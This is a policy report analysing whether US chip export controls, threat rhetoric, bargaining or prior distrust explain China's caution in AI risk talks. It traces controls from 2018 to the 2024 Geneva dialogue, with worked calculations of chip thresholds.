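# Chip Export Controls or Threat Rhetoric: Why China Has Been Reluctant in AI Risk Talks

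## The claim, the rival explanations and what each predicts

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and both governments say it carries risks as well as benefits. In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that experts from the two governments should meet to discuss those risks. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In August 2024 Beijing said a second round would come "at an appropriate time", according to Asia News Network's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*, but none came for two years. Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials next met to discuss AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on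 AI* (2026).

Many American accounts blame this thin record largely on Chinese reluctance. If they are right, two possible causes of that reluctance are American. One is export controls. Since October 2022, US rules have required a licence, which Washington often refuses, to send advanced AI chips or the tools for making them to China. The other is what this report calls the threat narrative. American researchers, companies and officials have often presented China's progress in AI as a danger that the United States must outrun or stop. The controls and the narrative developed over the same period, so it is hard to tell which Beijing was reacting to, if either.

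The premise that China has been reluctant is also open to dispute. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire writes that the Chinese government "has long sought such a dialogue". McGuire led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, so he was in a position to know which side was seeking talks.

### AI chips and the reach of a US licence

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Most are graphics processing units, originally designed to draw images on screens, and the American company Nvidia sells the best known. To train a large language model, a developer runs an enormous body of text through it and repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers so that its predictions improve. This takes so much arithmetic that a single chip would be far too slow, so developers split the work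 among many thousands of chips. They need many more to serve the finished model to users.

Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, and that the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. China makes its own chips, but not on this scale. McGuire expected its 2026 production to equal about 2 percent of the AI computing power of US firms. A Chinese developer that cannot buy foreign chips in bulk therefore has few other sources of computing power.

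The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It mainly measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that does 600 trillion eight-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, the level at which a chip needs a licence for China, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also needs one if its TPP per unit of area is high enough, because a buyer could otherwise wire together more small chips to get the same performance. BIS introduced these measures in 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just under the first thresholds, according to the Congressional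 Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

A licence requirement falls short of a ban because exporters can apply to BIS, which decides according to a published policy. For the strongest chips, the policy was long a "presumption of denial", under which BIS refuses by default but may still approve. In January 2026, BIS moved some chips to case-by-case review with strict conditions, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains.

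These controls would have little force if they stopped at the American border, because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that American firms design. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction abroad. Suppose a company in Beijing orders a powerful chip from a factory in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) treats the chip as an American-controlled item if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment, including testing machines, is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines or design software somewhere, so nearly every advanced chip qualifies. The factory then needs a US licence if it knows that the chip is bound for China, or if the chip is bound for a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent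 is in China. From Beijing's side, then, Washington has restricted what Taiwanese and South Korean firms may sell, as well as what American firms may sell.

### What counts as reluctance

Outsiders can only infer the Chinese leadership's reluctance from its conduct. At least five kinds of conduct, not all equally good evidence, have been described as reluctance: declining to meet, sending diplomats when the other side sent engineers, turning the conversation to chips, refusing commitments, and letting a channel lapse.

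Declining to meet is the clearest sign of reluctance, and by this measure China was more willing to discuss AI than nuclear weapons in 2024. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024), in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, report that Beijing declined to schedule a second meeting on nuclear arms control and gave no substantive answer to three American proposals for reducing strategic risk. That same spring, it sent a delegation to Geneva to talk about AI.

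The complaint that China sent diplomats instead of technical experts comes from Americans. McGuire writes that Washington sent leading technical experts to Geneva while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls, and Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, describes much the same mismatch. Yet the White House's own *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists China's science ministry, planning commission, internet regulator and industry ministry alongside its foreign ministry. "Diplomats" is therefore probably too simple a description, although the list doesn't show who spoke or how much they knew about AI.

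China certainly raised chips at the meeting, since its own summary, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), records a protest against American "restrictions and repression". But a delegation can raise chips and discuss risks on the same day, and according to the same summary, both sides acknowledged that AI poses risks. The protest is therefore weak evidence of reluctance unless it kept the two sides from discussing anything else.

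Refusing commitments is more serious, and McGuire's argument rests mainly on this charge. He rates China's willingness to make robust commitments on AI safety, and to keep them, as low. But a specific refusal is hard to find. Neither government's summary of the Geneva talks mentions a commitment that one side proposed and the other rejected. Later in 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should decide on any use of nuclear weapons, though people can disagree about how much that proves. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, and that each thought the policy a good idea anyway.

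Keeping the channel open depended on both governments. The US administration that had arranged the Geneva meeting left office in January 2025, and its successor would also have had to agree to a second round.

### The challenge to the premise

If McGuire is right that Beijing long sought a dialogue, "declining to meet" is a poor description of Chinese policy on AI, but his remark does not clear China of the other acts. He says Beijing wanted the meetings because it hoped to get technology out of them, and he offers this as a reason for Washington to tighten controls. Because the remark supports his own argument, it would be a mistake to treat it as a reluctant concession from a critic of China.

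Other evidence suggests that some of the reluctance was American, which a theory about China alone would not explain. When a new AI channel was under discussion in May 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he would be "very wary of it". He doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected theft of intellectual property. At the White House summit that September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed there to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

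### Four explanations

According to the controls explanation, the chip rules made China reluctant. Beijing had watched Washington cite national security to cut off its supply of chips, and came to see AI safety proposals as more of the same. If this is right, China would have sent its engineers and talked about risks had there been no controls, whatever American commentators were writing. A 2026 warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, fits this explanation. According to a column in Jewish World Review, the account warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. But it was the columnist who traced this fear to export controls and blacklists, and the warning by itself fits two of the other explanations equally well.

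According to the rhetoric explanation, China has been reluctant because of what Americans say. A Chinese official reads that the United States must win a race against his country and that a Chinese lead in AI would be a catastrophe. Washington then invites him to discuss slowing down or accepting limits, and he may reasonably wonder whether safety is another way for the United States to win. If rhetoric is the main cause, milder language would have produced better talks even with every chip rule in place, and repealing the rules while the language stayed harsh would have achieved little.

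According to the bargaining explanation, China wants talks mainly as a way to obtain technology, so its complaints about chips are an opening position rather than a grievance that keeps it away. This is McGuire's reading of Geneva. Making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another is called linkage. In the trade at stake here, "chips for safety", Washington eases its controls and Beijing accepts safety commitments. Singer says that the United States rejected such a deal in 2024. The Congressional Research Service cites reports from August 2025 that Beijing also wanted looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips depend on, as part of a trade deal.

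The prior-distrust explanation attributes China's reluctance to a distrust of such talks that is older than both the chip controls and the threat narratives. McGuire, who holds this view together with the bargaining one, writes that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they partly blame the Soviet decline on concessions made in such talks. He adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which taught American and Soviet leaders to take preventing catastrophe seriously. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). His remark supports this explanation because it is about limits in general. China's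 silence on nuclear risk reduction also fits, since no chips were at stake there. But long-standing distrust cannot by itself explain why China agreed to talks in 2023 and again in 2026.

The four lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | When controls tighten | When controls ease | When rhetoric rises and controls stay put | What Chinese officials complain of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | More reluctance, soon after the new rule | Less reluctance | Little change | Chip rules and company blacklists |
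| Words | Little change, unless harsher language comes with the rule | Little change while the language stays harsh | More reluctance | Talk of a China threat and of an AI race |
| Bargaining | China still comes, and presses harder on chips | A further request, or fading interest in talks | Little change | The particular chips and tools it wants |
| Prior distrust | Little change | Little change, and still no binding limits | Little change | Unequal limits and American motives in general |

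The last column is the least informative, though it looks the easiest to check, because both the controls explanation and the bargaining explanation predict complaints about chips. Official complaints are also biased toward things the other government can change. The Commerce Department can withdraw a rule, but no American official can withdraw an essay or a chief executive's testimony, so a Chinese negotiator has good reason to dwell on the rule even if the essay offended him more. Threat rhetoric might therefore do a good deal of harm without appearing in an official summary.

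China's response to a new rule is a better test. If controls cause the reluctance, Beijing should cancel talks or stay silent; if it is bargaining, it should attend with a longer list of demands. But there have been very few meetings, and controls and rhetoric usually change together, because officials who announce a rule usually give a speech explaining why China makes it necessary. Controls can also tighten and ease in the same year. In 2025 the Trump administration added 65 Chinese entities to its trade blacklist and also approved the sale of some AI chips that it had earlier held back, according to the Congressional Research Service. Whether that year counts as a tightening or an easing depends on which of these changes Beijing cared about more.

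The bargaining explanation's prediction for what happens when controls ease is somewhat suspect, because it allows for China either to ask for more or to lose interest. Almost anything that happened after a concession could therefore count in the explanation's favour. To make the prediction testable, its defenders would have to name beforehand the concession that should satisfy Beijing.

The explanations are also compatible. A government that already suspects American proposals for limits will see a chip rule as proof that it was right, and one that has just lost its chip supply will find the threat narratives easier to believe.

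The causes may also affect different decisions. Attending a meeting requires little of China, especially a meeting of the kind MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, where specialists compare their methods for testing AI models and nobody gives anything up. Accepting a limit on its own AI development would be a major concession. China could attend talks because it wants chips and refuse to sign anything because it distrusts the United States, which is roughly how McGuire describes it. In that case, a new chip rule might make China more eager to meet, since it would have more to ask for, but less willing to accept limits, since it would have further to catch up.

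## 2018 to November 2023: the first chip controls and Beijing's response

Beijing had been dealing with American technology restrictions for more than four years before the October 2022 chip rule. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, for seven years. ZTE had admitted shipping American goods to Iran in breach of sanctions, and the department concluded that it had then lied about punishing the staff involved. ZTE could not build its products without American chips, and within a month it had stopped its main operations. Trump intervened after Xi appealed to him, and in July the department lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and a change of management.

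Beijing could draw more than one lesson from this. A single order from an American government office had brought a large Chinese company close to collapse. That May, Xi told a gathering of Chinese scientists that China could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. But an American president had also traded away a technology restriction at Xi's request, which gave Beijing a good reason to keep bringing up such restrictions in later talks.

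Huawei, a much bigger company, got no reprieve. In May 2019 BIS put it on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, which meant American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC kept making the chips Huawei designed, but stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020, after BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to the company in May and tightened it in August. In December BIS also blacklisted SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. All these measures applied to named companies, so a Chinese AI developer that was not on the list could still buy as many of Nvidia's best chips as it could afford.

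In these years Chinese diplomats were also discussing the dangers of AI at the United Nations. In April 2018, the month of the ZTE ban, they told a meeting in Geneva that China favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they did not propose a ban on developing them. They also defined such weapons very narrowly, as machines that few armies would want because nobody could stop them once they had started and they could teach themselves to exceed their makers' expectations. China was thus already wary of limits that would require it to give anything up, even when it could still buy almost any chip.

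China set out its views more fully in December 2021, in a position paper on military AI for the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also covers the talks on autonomous weapons. China urged the major powers to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also asked governments not to overstretch the concept of national security and to remove artificial barriers to technology. In November 2022, about six weeks after the chip rule, China submitted a second paper, on AI ethics, in which it objected to exclusive groups of countries and to malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development.

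The complaint about barriers therefore predates the October 2022 chip rule, which is a problem for anyone who dates China's resentment from that rule. It does not predate the measures against ZTE and Huawei, so controls could still explain China's reluctance if the account starts in 2018. But anyone making that argument has to explain why restrictions on phone and telecoms companies would have made China reluctant to talk about AI.

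### The rule of October 2022

For years American officials had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals in important technologies, a policy they called the "sliding scale". National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan abandoned that policy in a speech on 16 September 2022, saying that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He did not name China in that passage, though he later spoke of a competitor determined to overtake American technological leadership. He also said that sanctions had forced Russia's army to use chips from dishwashers, and he concluded that export controls could be more than a preventive tool and serve as a "strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries.

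BIS had already written to Nvidia in late August to say that it needed a licence to sell its two best AI chips to China. The general rule followed on 7 October, three weeks after the speech. American researchers had argued for chip controls for some years. Senior officials hailed the rule as a "paradigm shift", according to Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*.

Its best-known part concerned chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) explains that BIS required a licence for a chip that both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS later named the processing measure total processing performance. Communication speed matters because chips that train a large model together must constantly pass each other their results, so a chip that calculates quickly but communicates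 slowly spends part of its time waiting.

BIS also wanted to stop China from making such chips itself. Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) lists a new control entry for advanced chipmaking equipment, alongside entries for chips and the computers that contain them. Exporters also needed a licence to send even ordinary American goods to a Chinese factory if they knew it made advanced chips. BIS defined these as logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, working memory with features of 18 nanometres or less, and flash storage with at least 128 layers. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea had passed all of these thresholds years earlier.

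The limits on US persons were more unusual. A US person is an American citizen, a permanent resident, a company organised under American law or anyone in the United States. The rule required US persons to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at a Chinese factory, even if nothing in the factory was American. BIS interpreted "support" broadly to include authorising a shipment and servicing a machine, which meant inspecting, testing, calibrating or repairing it. Within days, toolmakers were pulling American engineers out of Chinese plants.

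The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the industry almost no warning. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) records that the limits on chipmaking equipment took effect on the day of the announcement, those on US persons five days later and those on chips on 21 October. In reply to companies' complaints, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argues that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile the tools and parts they needed. The short notice was a sensible way to enforce the controls, but it also gave Beijing no chance to negotiate before they took effect.

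The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the controls by citing three uses of advanced computing that it said harmed American interests: weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. A year later the bureau added that China sought AI models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. It described its approach as "calibrated" and said it had tried not to interfere unduly with ordinary trade.

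Sullivan's aim was wider than keeping chips from China's military. That narrower aim would in principle have allowed sales to a shopping website, but seeking the largest possible lead meant restricting civilian customers too. The rule covered every customer in China. American officials defended this by arguing that a data centre serving shoppers by day could train a military model by night without an inspector knowing. But a Chinese official who had read both the speech and the rule could reasonably conclude that the speech was the better guide to what Washington wanted.

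Some people on the Chinese side had noticed the speech. In an opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN that November, Lamb (2022) discussed Sullivan's remarks and wrote that the new US National Security Strategy had a Cold War mentality. CGTN labelled the piece as the author's own view, so it is poor evidence of what the leadership thought. The speech and the rule also came only three weeks apart, so even a clear official protest that autumn would not have shown which one Beijing objected to more.

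### The revision of October 2023

Nvidia found a way around the chip thresholds in about a month. A chip needed a licence only if it met the thresholds for both processing power and communication speed, so Nvidia could keep the processing power and slow the communication. The result was the A800, an A100 whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Nvidia later did much the same to the more powerful H100 and sold it as the H800. Chinese companies legally bought large numbers of both.

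BIS closed this route on 17 October 2023. It wrote that it had learned that chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. The revised rule dropped the communication test, which according to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* was enough to block the A800 and H800, along with several Intel and AMD chips.

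To stop buyers from wiring together more small chips, BIS added a test of performance density, a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the figure by adding older planar circuitry. According to National Law Review (2023), a chip was now controlled if it exceeded the threshold for either TPP or performance density.

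The two measures together defined two classes of restricted data-centre chip. The upper class covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Exporters needed a licence for these, which BIS would presume to deny for China. The lower class covered chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Exporters could send these to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days, if the government did not object.

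BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China. For most of these destinations, it would approve licences by default unless the buyer was headquartered in China.

BIS discussed AI much more in its explanation of the revision than it had in its explanation of the original rule. It described "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" and listed hypersonic missiles, automatic target recognition and cyber attacks among the possible uses. Western governments were using very similar language that autumn to explain why the world needed to cooperate on AI safety, while BIS used it to justify keeping the technology from China.

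### Why the A100 needs a licence and the H20 does not

The rule gives an exact formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can do per second. The 2 reflects chipmakers' convention of counting each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Data-sheet speeds normally include this doubling already, so one can just multiply them by the number of bits.

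NVIDIA (2021) lists the A100's speed as 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, at 624 trillion operations per second, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. A seller therefore gains nothing by quoting the speed at one bit length rather than another. Where the products differ, BIS uses the highest. BIS ignores the doubled speeds that the data sheet gives for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero.

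The A100's silicon measures 826 square millimetres, according to NVIDIA (2020). Its density is its TPP of 4,992 divided by 826, or about 6.04. The A100 therefore qualifies for the upper class on both measures, with a TPP 4 percent above the threshold of 4,800 and a density 2 percent above the threshold of 5.92. It also communicates at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, the other threshold in the 2022 rule. BIS very probably set all three thresholds with this chip in mind.

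An A100 cut in half illustrates how the density test works. Each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, and two wired together would do roughly the work of the original. But each half would also have half the area, so its density would still be 6.04 and it would still need a licence. A quarter of an A100 would not need one, because its TPP of 1,248 is below the floor of 1,600. BIS seems to have accepted this, presumably because a buyer who needs four chips to replace one pays much more for packaging, wiring and electricity.

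Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within these limits. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) puts its 16-bit speed at about 148 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference* (2023) lists 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives the same TPP. The H20 belongs to the same family as the H100 and H200, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls it a degraded H200. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the silicon area of both the H100 and the H200 as 814 square millimetres. If the H20 uses the same piece of silicon, its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.91.

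| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Density | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Licence, presumption of denial |
| H100 | about 990 | about 15,840 | 814 | about 19.5 | Licence, presumption of denial |
| H20 | about 148 | about 2,368 | 814 | about 2.91 | Neither licence nor notification |

The H20's TPP is 32 points below the lower class's threshold of 2,400. At that threshold, its density would have been about 2.95, well over the 1.6 limit that applies there, and Nvidia would have had to notify BIS of each sale and wait. The H20 was further from the density limit of 3.2, which a chip of its size would have crossed only with a TPP of about 2,605. But that limit still ruled out a smaller and cheaper piece of silicon, because anything under 740 square millimetres would have pushed the density above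 3.2. Nvidia had to use a very large piece of silicon and get little computing out of it, with about 41 percent fewer processing blocks than the H100.

The H20 had little computing power, but BIS no longer restricted chips based on communication speed and did not restrict them based on memory at all, so Nvidia could make both fast. The H20 exchanges data at 900 gigabytes per second, faster than the A100, and reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. When answering a user, a model must reread its stored numbers for each new piece of text, so memory speed often limits how fast it runs. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, estimated that one of the new chips for China would run language models over 20 percent faster than the H100. The H20 had only about 15 percent of the H100's speed for training, where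 arithmetic matters most.

Patel and his colleagues published this on 9 November 2023, just over three weeks after the revision, and by then Nvidia already had samples. The controls of this period therefore hurt Chinese companies that wanted to train the largest models much more than those that wanted to run models for customers. They were also unpredictable, since a chip that a Chinese company could buy legally one year might need a licence the next. That uncertainty may have affected Beijing's trust in Washington as much as the chips' reduced performance did.

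### How Beijing answered

China first reacted verbally, with a foreign ministry spokeswoman accusing Washington on 8 October 2022 of abusing export controls to preserve its technological supremacy. Five weeks later, Xi met Biden in Bali and complained about trade and technology wars. But he also agreed that officials should resume work on subjects such as climate, which Beijing had broken off in August over Taiwan.

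On 12 December China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, which put its objection on the record with little downside. The United States replied that the controls concerned national security and that the WTO should not judge them. China was unlikely to win anything through the complaint, because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeal body. That body had been unable to hear cases since 2019, so a losing government could appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

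The next step did cost an American company money. On 31 March 2023, the day Japan announced its own controls on chipmaking tools, China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. On 21 May the regulator announced that Micron had failed the review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying the company's products. Mainland China accounted for roughly a tenth of Micron's revenue. Chinese buyers could replace its memory chips with South Korean or Chinese ones, so Beijing could act against Micron without doing itself much harm.

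On 3 July China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced that exporters would need a licence for gallium and germanium from 1 August. Manufacturers use these metals in radar, fibre optics, infrared equipment and certain chips, and China produced nearly all the world's raw gallium and more than half of its germanium. The announcement came three days after the Netherlands, home of the leading maker of chip lithography machines, published its export controls on them, and three days before the US Treasury secretary arrived in Beijing. MOFCOM had copied Washington's method, including its national security justification. Recorded exports of both metals fell to zero in August while companies waited for licences, then partly recovered. On 20 October, three days after the revised American rule, MOFCOM announced a similar requirement for some kinds of graphite, which battery makers need.

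None of these measures concerned AI risk. China answered trade restrictions with a trade complaint and trade restrictions of its own, several of them timed to follow a particular American or allied step. It also kept talking to the United States. When the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, visited Beijing in August 2023, the two commerce ministries agreed to exchange information about how they enforced export controls, and officials held the first such meeting during her stay.

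On 18 October 2023, a day after the revision, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing on his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Much of it would have been familiar to Western governments. China called for testing AI systems according to their level of risk and for keeping AI under human control, and it supported talks at the United Nations on an international body to govern the technology. It also opposed "creating barriers and disrupting the global AI supply chain" through monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, a clear reference to the US chip controls.

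The initiative was probably a reply to the whole year of controls, or to more than that, and not just to the revised rule. The dates fit well, but officials can hardly have drafted overnight a document for the president to present to visiting heads of state. The initiative's complaint about barriers repeats what China had written in December 2021, though its references to monopolies and supply chains are closer to the subject of chips than anything in the earlier paper. Beijing included these grievances in a document about safety, but it did not yet make any part of the initiative depend on another, and it did not offer risk testing in exchange for chips.

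### Bletchley and the controls explanation

Two weeks later, on 1 and 2 November, the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui. He shared a stage with Raimondo, whose department had just tightened the chip rule, and told the meeting that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. China signed the summit's declaration with the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries. The signatories agreed that the most advanced AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that governments should work together to understand the risks.

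If chip controls simply made China unwilling to talk about AI risk, we would expect Wu to have stayed at home. The revision was the harshest chip measure in a year, and it closed the route Chinese companies had been using to get their best chips. China could also have explained a refusal easily, and it would have embarrassed Washington. Beijing sometimes refuses meetings over American sanctions, and it makes the reason clear when it does. In June 2023 it declined a meeting between the two countries' defence ministers in Singapore while its minister, Li Shangfu, remained under US sanctions.

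The year before Bletchley is less informative because there were no official US–China talks on AI risk for Beijing to abandon. The limited evidence points the same way. At a conference in The Hague in February 2023, four months after the first rule, China joined the United States and some 60 other countries in endorsing a call for the responsible military use of AI. That same month Washington, not Beijing, postponed the US secretary of state's visit to Beijing after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States.

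Those who blame the chip controls for China's reluctance can fairly object that Bletchley was a weak test of its willingness to discuss AI risk. Britain was the host, and the declaration bound nobody. China also had a selfish reason to attend, since staying away would have left others to write the rules. The British kept part of the summit for a smaller group, and China was not among the governments that agreed on the second day to cooperate in testing new models. Joining a meeting of 28 delegations is also much easier than discussing one's own weaknesses with the Americans alone. And nobody can know how much more China would have offered at Bletchley without the chip rules.

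These objections leave open a weaker version of the explanation, that the controls made China less willing to accept limits on its own AI but had little effect on whether it would attend talks. The events of 2022 and 2023 neither confirm nor refute this, because nobody asked China to accept such limits.

The bargaining and prior-distrust explanations both fit this period better, since both allow for China to attend talks and complain. It is harder to choose between them. If Beijing mainly wanted chips, one would expect it to have stated its terms somewhere, but it did not do so in public. Wu's remark about equal rights and the December 2021 paper are closer to a general suspicion of rules that favour whoever is ahead. On the other hand, a summit with dozens of delegations is a poor place for a private bargain, and Beijing had learned from the ZTE affair that an American president was the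 person to ask. Xi met Biden near San Francisco on 15 November 2023 and agreed there to talks on AI risk, two days before the revised chip rule took effect.

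## November 2023 to January 2025: the Geneva talks and the demand to discuss chips

Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks when they met at a country house in Woodside, south of San Francisco. Beijing thought the agreement important enough to announce separately, in a short Xinhua dispatch titled *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced in private that the technology required some cooperation, though he thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

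The two governments described the agreement differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through government talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, found the Chinese statement vaguer. Beijing listed government talks on AI among the agreed items but did not specify that they would be about risk, so Washington expected a focus on safety that Beijing had not promised.

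Both leaders also brought up technology controls at Woodside. Biden said that the United States would keep preventing its advanced technology from being used against its own security, "without unduly limiting trade and investment". Xi said that stifling China's technological progress deprived the Chinese people of their right to development. The White House listed export control enforcement among the subjects on which officials would keep consulting, but that channel, which the two commerce ministries had set up in August, dealt only with enforcement. Beijing had no meeting at which Washington would negotiate the controls themselves, so it had good reason to raise them in other meetings.

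### What Washington ruled out beforehand

The talks took six months to arrange. In a phone call on 2 April 2024, Xi warned Biden that China would not "sit back and watch" if Washington insisted on containing its high-tech development. Later that month Wang Yi and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, agreed in Beijing to go ahead with the talks. On 7 May, a week before the meeting, the US Commerce Department confirmed that it had revoked some licences for sales to Huawei, which Intel and Qualcomm had reportedly been using to supply chips for its laptops and phones. China went ahead with the meeting anyway, although the controls explanation would lead one to expect it to cancel or postpone.

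American officials told reporters before the talks what they would and would not discuss. One said the talks were "scoped to be focused on risk and safety", particularly the technical risks of advanced systems, and were not aimed at particular deliverables (Nextgov, *US, China to meet on AI risks*, 2024). *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, by Martina and Hunnicutt, quotes an official who ruled out technical collaboration and joint research on the most advanced AI, and who added that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation." The same official said China's use of AI often undermined the security of the United States and its allies, and that the talks would let Washington raise this directly.

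China described the agenda more broadly. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the two sides had agreed to discuss technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item was broad enough to include chips, so the Chinese delegation was entitled to raise them under the agenda Beijing had published, although Americans later described it as changing the subject. The delegation also knew that it would get nothing, because Washington had said so in advance.

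### The two statements

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. The magazine The Diplomat pointed out that Biden announced steep tariff increases on Chinese goods the same day, including one that quadrupled the duty on electric vehicles to over 100 percent.

The White House published a short statement afterwards. China's foreign ministry published its account on the WeChat page of the department that handles relations with North America and Oceania. Geopolitechs, a newsletter about Chinese technology policy, translated the ministry's account.

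| | US statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department; no Chinese name | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's North America department, with Chhabra and Center |
| US bodies | White House, State Department, Commerce Department | National Security Council, State Department, Commerce Department |
| Chinese bodies | Ministries of foreign affairs, science and industry; state planner; internet regulator; Communist Party's foreign affairs office | The same |
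| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Risk | An exchange on each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | An exchange on risks and governance; both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks |
| Benefits | AI for sustainable development, in rich and poor countries alike | AI for economic and social development |
| Global rules | Further work towards a consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework, with the United Nations in the leading role |
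| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US restrictions and pressure on China in AI |
| Next step | Open lines of communication | Carrying out what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco |

The two governments' statements closely match on who attended. The White House did not mention China's protest about restrictions, and the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention the American charge of misuse. Neither statement named a specific danger, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that escapes its developers' control. Neither mentioned nuclear weapons or gave a date for another meeting.

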